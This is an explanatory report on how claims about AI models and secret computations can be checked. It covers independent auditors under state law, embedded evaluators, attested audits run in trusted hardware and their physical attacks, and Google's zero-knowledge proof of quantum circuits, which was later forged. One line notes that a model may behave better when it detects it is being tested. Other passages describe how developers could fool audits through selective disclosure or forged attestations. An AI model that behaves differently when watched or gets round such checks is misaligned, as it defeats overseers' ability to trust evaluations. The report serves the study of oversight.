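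The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same redaction clause as California's law, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

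Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, compared with five years for its other redacted documents. Under the Act, state officials receive the report "with redactions" even when they ask for it, so they don't automatically see more than the public does.

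The auditor has to answer a narrower question than METR did, which is whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published framework. A developer could write a weak framework, follow it and pass. The auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, which should at least let readers see how much the audit examined.

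### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR to review its reports, and OpenAI invited the people who investigated its agents. In Illinois, developers will also choose their auditors, although neither side is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. A company that picks its reviewer can avoid one that was too critical last time, and even an unpaid reviewer knows this.

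METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because it needed them to analyse so much data. A reviewer that refuses payment can therefore still depend on the company, and may value continued access to its models and records more than a fee.

Paying reviewers can also create a more familiar problem, a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate or depending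 on it financially or operationally.

Few organisations can do the work without such a tie. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that evaluators need a viable business model and that nobody has settled who should pay them. A levy on developers, distributed by a public body, would separate the money from the choice of reviewer, but the California and Illinois laws do not create one.

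### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Because they could look through internal records and talk to staff, they would depend less on the company's selection of documents than reviewers of a finished report do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, while problems like the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

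Giving evaluators better access doesn't determine what the public can read. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. Readers could then see which claims an evaluator had checked, even if most of the evidence stayed secret.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early discussions with several other organisations. The METR team has six members, according to comments by security specialists in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One of the specialists, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, welcomed the step but argued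 that six people cannot audit a company of this kind, because reading its internal documents would take most of their time.

At OpenAI, the plan ran into a dispute over contact between staff and evaluators. CNBC reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who rely on interviews to find out what a company's documents omit would learn less.

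On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners and welcomes the investigations. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

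## Audits run inside trusted hardware

A program could do the reviewer's job by reading the model and the test questions, publishing a score, and shutting down without keeping anything it had read. Unlike METR's staff, who might worry about being invited back, a program has no stake in future access. But the developer has to be sure that the program won't leak the model, and the public has to be sure that the developer ran this program and not an altered copy. Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to give outsiders assurances of this kind.

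Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, suggest that TEEs might serve as a modern version of the trusted third party. All six work at Microsoft, which rents out TEEs through its Azure cloud.

### How the chip signs a result

Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) such as Intel's SGX protect a single application, while newer ones such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Engineers often call the protected area an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. When a TEE loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of the program and its starting configuration, called the program's measurement.

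When the program requests an attestation, it can add a short message, which the hardware signs together with the measurement. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of the program it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the verifier can compute the reference value itself.

Attestation is useful for audits because the program can put a test result in the short message. The program can also use the message to receive secrets. It generates a pair of encryption keys inside the enclave, puts the public key in the message and does not share the private key. Anyone who has checked the attestation can then encrypt a file that only this program can open.

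Russinovich and colleagues call an attestation a "confidential computing proof" when it certifies a statement about secret data. Suppose the owner of a secret database wants to prove that a query returns a particular answer. The public statement consists of the database's hash, the query and the answer, and the database itself is the witness. The owner runs a program that both sides have agreed on:

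1. The program reads the statement from its initial memory, which the hardware has measured.
2. It reads the witness from outside the enclave.
3. It checks that the database has the stated hash and that the query gives the stated answer.
4. If both checks succeed, it requests an attestation and returns this as the proof.

The verifier has to confirm that the attestation comes from hardware it trusts, that the measured program performs those checks, and that the measured memory contains the right statement. If the hardware works as intended, the owner can get a valid attestation only by giving the program a database that passes. The attestation reveals nothing else about the database, because it covers only measurements the hardware took before the database arrived. The verifier should review the code carefully, since it will never see the details of the run.

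Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent TEEs at less than 10%, whereas zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic alternative, require several orders of magnitude more computing than the computation itself. Attestations are also small. A compressed one from AMD's SEV-SNP is about 640 bytes, and a laptop can verify it in 13 milliseconds.

The drawback is having to trust the hardware. If overheating causes an undetected bit flip, a TEE may sign a false statement, while the same fault in a zero-knowledge prover would produce a proof that fails to verify. But a TEE can combine secrets from parties who don't trust each other. A zero-knowledge prover has to hold the entire witness, so it couldn't easily test one company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions.

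### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for that situation. The developer won't share its model's weights, and the auditor won't show the developer its questions, which would make it easy to cheat. The computer may belong to a cloud company that neither of them trusts. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test, and the audit then runs as follows:

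1. An enclave starts from a public software image, generates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation of the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the weights and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test's code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which malicious code in either upload cannot interfere with the rest of the enclave.
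4. The enclave publishes the overall score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. It then shuts down.

The audit certifies that a model with a given hash got a given score on a test with a given hash, without revealing the model's weights or the test questions to the public.

The protocol also covers the model's later use. The developer loads the model into another enclave, which compares the hash of the weights with the one in the audit certificate and stops if they differ. Each reply to a user comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. An insurer could not pass an audit with one model, decide claims with another and still produce valid attestations. The check would also catch mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. A user who receives a harmful reply could take the attestation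 to the regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments in Amazon's cloud. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about 8 billion weights, and had to quantise it, reducing each weight to four bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). The prototype showed that the protocol runs, but the model and benchmarks are all public, so there were no real secrets to protect.

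They repeated the tests without an enclave on two ordinary servers and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. Speed is measured in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
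| Ordinary server, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 10% slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because AWS charges for a larger machine, part of which the enclave can't use. The lack of a GPU mattered far more, because at these speeds 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU.

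By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. Their stated figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary four-core server with the GPU. They expect that GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also noted in 2025 that such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which would rule out the largest models.

For models that don't fit, the protocol has an optional first stage. The developer quantises the full model inside an enclave and receives a certificate that links the hashes of the two versions. The developer can then deploy the full model and cite the audit of the quantised one. The certificate establishes where the quantised model came from, but the two versions may behave differently. In the prototype, the 4-bit model in the enclave gave 12 toxic replies out of 500 and the 16-bit model gave 13, but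 the 4-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute that gap to its lower-precision weights and a different context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A regulator would need to know how much quantisation affects a test before relying on the quantised model's score.

An attested score has the same weaknesses as any other test score. The questions may be badly chosen, and a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

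### When the software is secret

The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues lets anyone inspect the enclave's software image, but some companies want to keep their software secret too. Suppose a company runs a proprietary AI agent in a TEE and claims that the code has no backdoor. A customer receives an attestation with the measurement a93f, which the company confirms is the correct reference value. The customer now knows that the company is running the program it says it is running, but not what that program does.

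*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that attestation alone gives users too little evidence unless they build and install all the software themselves and can review the hardware. It recommends transparency because public scrutiny can expose flaws sooner, though it concedes that open-source software has had serious vulnerabilities. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues likewise observe that users who can authenticate code still need evidence that it is trustworthy. They propose a public ledger of signed claims about how a program was written, built and reviewed. The ledger makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a false claim, but somebody still has to examine the code that is kept secret.

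Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, a workshop paper from October 2026, proposes to have a TEE do this. Imamura works for Acompany, a Japanese firm with a confidential computing laboratory. His proposal has almost the same name as the one by Schnabl and colleagues, but it mainly concerns a program's source code, while theirs concerns a model's answers. It requires two tools that anyone can inspect. A builder turns source code into a finished program inside a TEE, an idea that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. An auditor, which here is a piece of software and not a person, examines the same source code inside a TEE. The whole procedure has seven steps:

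1. The company gives its source code to the builder and the auditor, and receives a certificate from each.
2. It installs the finished program on its server.
3. It sends both certificates to the customer.
4. The server attests to the measurement of the program that is running.
5. The customer verifies the build certificate. It computes the builder's measurement from the public release, and checks the chip's signature and the signed data.
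6. The customer verifies the audit certificate in the same way.
7. The customer compares the hashes in the two certificates with each other and with the measurement from step 4.

With invented four-character hashes, the customer would see this:

```
Build certificate:  source 7c1e, settings 40d2  ->  program a93f
Audit certificate:  source 7c1e, settings 40d2  ->  no serious problems found
Running program:    a93f
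```

The hash 7c1e appears in both certificates, so the auditor examined the same source code that the builder compiled. The measurement a93f appears in the build certificate and on the server, so the server is running the result of that build. The customer can conclude that the running program comes from source code that passed the audit, without having seen the program or its source code.

If the company audits a harmless program and installs a different one, the values won't match. An audit certificate for other source code would not contain 7c1e, and a substituted program would not have the measurement a93f. The company can't edit the certificates without invalidating the chip's signatures. It also can't use a tampered-with builder or auditor, because the measurement would differ from the public version's.

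The value of the verdict depends on the audit. A program that checks formal proofs can establish that the code has a precisely defined property under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, can show only that none of the inputs tried caused a failure. Another AI model could also review the code, in which case the certificate would include the prompts. Imamura lets the customer decide which verdicts to accept.

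His prototype tests a small part of this design. It runs on SGX, takes a Python script, checks its syntax and scans it for common security problems with a tool called Bandit. It produces a valid attestation containing hashes of the script and the results. This shows that existing audit software can run in a TEE without changes to its algorithms. But the prototype only generates audit certificates, so it doesn't test the builder or the customer's side of the procedure. A quick scan of one script is also much easier than fuzzing a large program or having an AI model review it.

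Imamura also describes a version for AI models with secret weights, which resembles the work of Schnabl and colleagues. The company publishes the software that runs the model but not the weights. The auditor tests the weights, for example on how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input, and signs the score together with a hash of the weights. The public software later hashes the weights it loads and includes that hash in its attestation. This version needs no builder, because the company uses the weight file as it is.

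Some gaps remain even if everything works as designed. A program may load a library from the server when it starts, and someone could replace that library without changing the program's measurement. A builder with a hidden flaw could insert a backdoor into clean source code, so customers must be able to inspect the builder. The certificates contain plain hashes of the source code and settings. Long source code is practically impossible to guess, but someone might guess a short settings file and confirm the guess against its hash. Imamura's security argument assumes that the secret files are unpredictable enough to prevent this. A salt like the one in the eight-entry log would remove the need for that assumption.

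### Showing only the audits that passed

In Imamura's scheme, the company decides which certificates to send, so it can run many audits and show the customer only the favourable ones. The chip's signature doesn't prevent this selective disclosure, because every certificate the company shows is genuine.

Suppose a bad system passes a given audit 10% of the time. If the company runs the audit n times independently, the probability that it gets at least one passing certificate to show is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

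The customer learns very little from a certificate if companies can repeat the audit and show only a pass. Suppose that half of all systems are bad, that good systems always pass, and that a bad system has a 10% chance of passing each attempt. By the formula that Colliard and colleagues applied to research papers, a system that passed its only attempt is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If every company makes up to twenty attempts, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88), or about 53%, which is hardly better than the 50% the customer started with. The certificate looks the same in both cases.

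Many audits involve chance, so repeating one can give a different result. Fuzzing uses random inputs, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on three set-ups, got MMLU scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and attribute the differences to random sampling. With a pass mark of 50%, that model would have passed twice and failed once. Even if an audit gives the same result every time, a company can try different tools or settings until one gives a pass.

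Imamura replies that customers should prescribe the audit configuration instead of accepting whatever certificate a company sends. The configuration is public and part of the signed data, so a customer can check that the company used the right one. This stops the company from choosing a lenient tool. If the prescribed audit involves chance, however, the company can still repeat it and discard the failures. Fixing the random seed in advance helps only partly, because the company can make a trivial change to its code and try again.

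The customer can therefore also set how many times the system must pass. If the rule requires passing three out of three independent runs, a bad system that passes a single run 10% of the time has a 0.1% chance of passing the audit. Even with twenty attempts, its chance of passing the audit at least once is only about 2%. But a good system that occasionally fails a run by bad luck will also fail this audit more often.

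Counting the attempts would be a more direct solution. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, a company can't secretly repeat the audit, because the auditor has to upload the encrypted test to a new enclave each time. In Imamura's scheme, the company can run the public audit software alone and as often as it likes. A public log of every run wouldn't reliably solve this, because whoever controls the server can cut its network connection before the software reports a failure, and a TEE doesn't prevent that.

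### Physical attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine attestation: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory, where it can observe or manipulate the data passing between them. The data are encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic. The same content at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, and these repetitions can reveal secrets.

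WireTap only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek reports that it was used to extract a secret attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted at the time. Battering RAM manipulates the signals to reach protected memory, and works on both Intel and AMD servers. According to KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, its interposer costs less than 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. The university says the necessary access could come through data centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

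The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks applied to Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory called DDR4 (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). The TEE.fail attack extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, including those with Xeon 6 processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* (2026) that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, which had made it easier to dismiss physical attacks as a laboratory problem.

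An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key can sign a report about any program, including one that never ran in a TEE. Chuang and colleagues did this with a key from a fully updated machine, so checking that the server had the latest security updates would not have exposed the forgery. They also ran a workload without any protection and passed the attestation for Nvidia's protected GPUs by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. They recovered a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors.

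A dishonest developer with such a key could claim any score for its model without running the test. It could also steal the test, because the auditor in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol encrypts its questions for whichever public key comes with a valid attestation, and a forged attestation could supply the developer's own key. Schnabl and colleagues counted physical attackers among the threats and relied on memory encryption to stop them. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which these attacks did not target, but they meant the protocol to work on TDX and SEV-SNP as well. Imamura's prototype ran on a third-generation Xeon, the generation that WireTap broke, though the machine was in one of Microsoft's data centres.

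Intel and AMD don't regard the attacks as flaws they need to fix. AMD announced no plans for a remedy in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel takes the same position and cites a 2021 document in which it described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel says an optional integrity mode on some newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't make that claim for WireTap. The researchers behind Battering RAM told SecurityWeek that software or firmware updates can't fix the weakness. Chuang and colleagues expect their kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future, since Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

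One response is to run the same audit on several kinds of TEE. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of having broken each of two platforms, independently. If a reader requires matching attestations from both, the chance that an attacker can forge the result is 0.25%. But the weights and questions are on both platforms, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is almost 10%.

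Operators can also show where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed their attack, some TEE services began checking that a processor was in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only processors on a list. Intel similarly advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and explains that owners can identify the machines they control by their platform certificates.

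Imamura concludes that a neutral third party should host the builder and the auditor, because a developer that hosts them has the motive and the physical access to forge certificates. He considers cloud companies natural candidates, since they guard their data centres closely and often keep the locations secret. The reader then has to trust the host's guards and technicians as well as the chip's maker. A cloud company that had invested in the developer would not be neutral, so choosing a host raises some of the same questions as choosing a human reviewer.

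## Google's proof of an unpublished quantum circuit

A cryptographic proof doesn't require a trusted reviewer or a guarded chip, but a bug in the program behind it can make it worthless. On 30 March 2026, Google's quantum computing team and co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation announced new quantum circuits that would break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer computing resources. They kept the circuits secret and published zero-knowledge proofs that they exist. About two weeks later, a security company exploited such a bug to forge a proof of a seemingly better circuit. By 1 June, a researcher in France had designed comparable circuits and published them in full.

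### The attack and its most expensive step

Bitcoin and Ethereum use an elliptic curve called secp256k1. Adding two points on the curve gives another point on it. A user chooses a secret 256-bit number k, computes the sum of k copies of a fixed point G, and publishes the result, P = [k]G. Anyone who could work backward from P to k could sign transactions as that user. Ordinary computers can't feasibly find k from P, but a large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

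A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, called gates, and is unrelated to the arithmetic circuits used in zero-knowledge proofs. The difficulty of running a quantum circuit depends largely on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical qubits, which together make error correction possible. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Performing these gates reliably takes substantial resources, and they account for most of the running time.

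Shor's algorithm spends most of its effort adding points on the curve. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, gave upper limits for two circuits that perform one addition, and estimated what the full attack would need with each:

| Version | One point addition | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,200 logical qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates |
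| Fewer gates | 1,425 logical qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 logical qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many qubits as Google's circuit. Another design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues estimated that their attack would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and could find a private key about nine minutes after the victim revealed the public key P. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

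### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had published their earlier attack circuits in full. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), a co-author of Google's paper, recalls finding the more efficient way to add points about a year earlier and, for the first time, meeting resistance to publishing such a result. He thought it possible but unlikely that a quantum computer able to run the attack would exist within years. If one did, some companies might not have replaced their cryptography in time. The zero-knowledge proofs were a compromise between publishing the result and withholding it.

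A researcher who finds a software security flaw usually warns the developer privately and publishes the details some months later, after a fix. Babbush and colleagues argue that elliptic-curve cryptography will take much longer to fix, so blueprints for attacking it should stay secret for longer. Some of it may never be fixed, because nobody can move bitcoins to safer cryptography if the owners have lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable.

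Keeping the whole result secret would also have been risky, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off preparing for it. But a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and Babbush and colleagues worried that an alarming estimate published without evidence could itself harm the system. A proof would let defenders check the estimate. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) report that Google engaged with the US government about the disclosure and urge other research teams to follow the same approach.

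### How a zkVM proves that a program ran

Google made its proofs with SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) from Succinct Labs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates zkVMs with a program that reads two secret numbers and outputs their sum. If the output is 5, the verifier learns that the prover supplied two numbers that add up to 5, but can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

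SP1 produces a proof in several stages:

1. A compiler translates the program into instructions for a simple processor, which SP1 simulates.
2. While the program runs, SP1 records the state of this processor at every step. The record is the execution trace.
3. Each instruction determines how one state must follow from the state before. SP1 expresses these rules as equations and proves that the whole trace satisfies them.
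4. Because the trace is very long, SP1 divides it into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece, and merges the proofs into one.
5. The merged proof could still leak information about the secret input. SP1 therefore wraps it in a second proof, of a type called Groth16, which is short and zero-knowledge.

The verifier checks the proof against a verification key derived from the compiled program. A proof about a different program would fail this check, so the key identifies the program much as the measurement does in a hardware attestation.

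Groth16 itself relies on elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues note the irony that a large quantum computer could forge their proof, although no such machine existed when they published it.

### Testing the secret circuit inside the proof

The secret input to Google's program is a file that lists the circuit's gates. The program does four things with it:

1. It computes the file's SHA-256 hash and makes this public as a commitment.
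2. It generates 9,024 random test inputs from the file.
3. It simulates the circuit on every test input and stops with an error if an answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits, the total operations and the average number of Toffoli gates per run, and checks them against public limits.

If the program finishes, SP1 can prove that it did. For the version with fewer qubits, Google uses this to prove that it has a circuit with the given hash that passed all 9,024 tests and used at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations.

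Ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate quantum circuits in general, but Google restricted its circuits to types of gates they can simulate efficiently. Each test also starts from definite points on the curve, whereas the real attack would process a huge number of points at once. The circuit has to return its scratch qubits to their original states, because failing to do so could spoil the final result of the computation, according to Papa's *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits* (2025).

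The proof reveals a little about Google's method, including that the attack processes the secret number in groups of bits. Babbush and colleagues considered the disclosure harmless because all recent designs do the same.

A circuit doesn't have to be right every time to be useful in an attack, so Google only set out to show that its circuits were right on at least 99% of inputs. If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent random tests is (1 − ε)^9024:

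| Wrong answers (ε) | Chance of passing all the tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 4 × 10^19 |
| 1% | 1 in 2^131 |

The tests therefore rule out an error rate of 1% with about as much certainty as cryptography can provide. They are much weaker evidence against an error rate of 0.01%, because a circuit with that rate has a good chance of passing.

### Searching for lucky tests

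The program feeds the circuit file into the function SHAKE256, which outputs a long string of random-looking bits, and derives the test inputs from those bits, much as the Fiat–Shamir transform derives a challenge from a hash. Any change to the circuit produces completely different tests. Otherwise, Google could have chosen inputs that its circuit got right, or designed a circuit to work on a fixed public list.

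A prover can still try many circuits. Flipping a qubit twice has no effect, so the prover can add pairs of flips to a circuit without changing what it computes. Each variant is a different file and gets 9,024 new tests. The prover can run these in an ordinary simulator, drop a variant at its first wrong answer, and produce a proof only for one that passes. If the circuit has an error rate of 0.1%, the prover would need to try about 8,300 variants on average, which is easy. At 1%, it would need about 2^131, which is impossible in practice. The guarantee that the circuit is at least 99% correct therefore holds against this kind of search, though a stronger guarantee might not hold.

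Participants in a public contest have used this trick. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest of that name, in which people and AI agents compete to design circuits for point addition that use fewer resources. The contest uses Google's method of generating tests. Its software adds 48 pairs of flips to each circuit, and each pair can act on either of two qubits, so a participant can choose among 2^48 variants. The best circuit as of 26 July passed all 9,024 official tests but gave wrong answers on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. By the formula above, a circuit with that error rate would pass about once in 34 million attempts.

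An attack can tolerate such a small error rate, so the circuit is still usable, but its perfect score on the official tests was misleading. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that choosing favourable tests can also lower the average number of Toffoli gates reported for a circuit, because that average comes from the same tests. There is no evidence that Google searched for lucky tests, but its proof can't rule this out.

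More tests would make the search harder. Ten times as many would make an error rate of 0.1% about as hard to hide as 1% is now, but would require roughly ten times as much simulation. Google could also have published the circuit's hash first and generated the tests from a public random number drawn later, which would have limited it to one attempt per published hash.

### From one addition to the whole attack

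Google proved only the figures for a single point addition. The figures for the full attack come from a separate calculation. Shor's algorithm has to process two 256-bit numbers. Taking 16 bits at a time gives 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. Each of the remaining 28 additions needs three lookups in a table of 2^16 points, which adds 3 × 2^16 Toffoli gates. For the version with fewer gates, the total is

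28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608) ≈ 64 million.

This is within the claimed limit of 70 million. The same calculation gives about 81 million for the version with fewer qubits, within its limit of 90 million. The full attack also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition. Anyone can check all of this, because the calculation uses published methods and doesn't depend on how the secret circuit works.

The consultancy Symbolic Software examined these steps before the forgery became public. Its *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* accepts that the calculation is reasonable but notes that the proof wouldn't catch a mistake in any other part of the attack. It also calls for a fuller analysis of how errors build up over 28 additions. If the errors add up, an error rate of 1% per addition could make the attack fail up to 28% of the time. The attacker could then run it again,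 so these failures would slow the attack but not prevent it.

The estimates of machine size and running time rest on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, and a proof about the circuit can't show whether those assumptions are realistic. One is that a machine with half a million physical qubits would have an error rate of about one in a thousand. Another is that each Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker can do half of the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves the much-discussed nine minutes.

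Symbolic Software nevertheless found this strong but incomplete evidence sufficient to advise its clients to design all new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. It reasoned that the risk of permanently exposing secrets by preparing too late outweighed the engineering effort wasted by preparing too early.

### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's. It certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's verification software accepted the proof. Ryan had found two flaws in the program that tested the circuits. He hadn't made a discovery in quantum computing or broken the cryptography of SP1.

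The first flaw let him hide the Toffoli gates. Every gate in the circuit file has a number from 0 to 17 that gives its type. The simulator uses this number twice, first to select which counter to increase and then to select the operation to perform on the qubits. Google's code didn't check that the number was in the valid range, presumably because every extra check increases the computation needed to produce a proof. In the compiled program, each selection uses a table of addresses for the code the processor should run next. Ryan gave his Toffoli gates numbers so large that the processor read past the end of the first table and took an address from the second one. It then ran the code that performs the gate without increasing the counter. The circuit still worked, but the Toffoli count stayed at zero.

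The second flaw let him do things that no quantum computer can. A Toffoli gate has to act on three different qubits, but the simulator also accepted a gate that used the same qubit three times. Such a gate flips a 1 to 0 and leaves a 0 unchanged. This erases the qubit's value, which a real quantum gate can't do because it must be reversible. Much of the difficulty of designing a quantum circuit is clearing temporary values without erasing information. Ryan could clear them instantly and build point addition from ordinary logic gates.

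Ryan's first working version needed 1,288 qubits, 113 too many to beat Google's smaller circuit. The most resource-intensive step was modular inversion, the equivalent of division in the curve's arithmetic. During the calculation, some numbers shrink and others grow. He adapted a technique from 2003 that stores both kinds in the same space, which reduced the count to 1,164 qubits. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

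The forged proof looked genuine because it was cryptographically valid. SP1 had correctly proved that Google's program ran on some secret input and reported these results. A verifier sees the circuit's hash, the limits, the verification key and the proof, but the zero-knowledge property hides the malformed gates. A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan could have claimed any number, such as 1.9 million, which would have looked like a modest improvement on Google's result.

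A trusted execution environment running the same program would have signed the same false count. METR's reviewers could have noticed strange gate numbers if they had been able to read the file, but no one outside Google could.

Google fixed the program. Since 15 April, the paper by Babbush and colleagues has carried a note that its second version patches a bug that undermined the proof's soundness. The revised paper contains new proofs and a verification key different from the forgery's, as expected after a change to the program. Trail of Bits says that the flaws don't affect Google's scientific claims. But from 30 March until the fix, anyone who relied on the proof alone also had to trust that Google hadn't exploited its own bugs.

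Ryan found the flaws only because Google had published its simulator with clear instructions. If Google had withheld the testing program as well as the circuit, outsiders could still have verified the proof but would have had little chance of discovering that the test was broken.

### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June, 63 days after the announcement, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on matching Google's circuits. Schrottenloher (2026) published two designs, with an explanation and working code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

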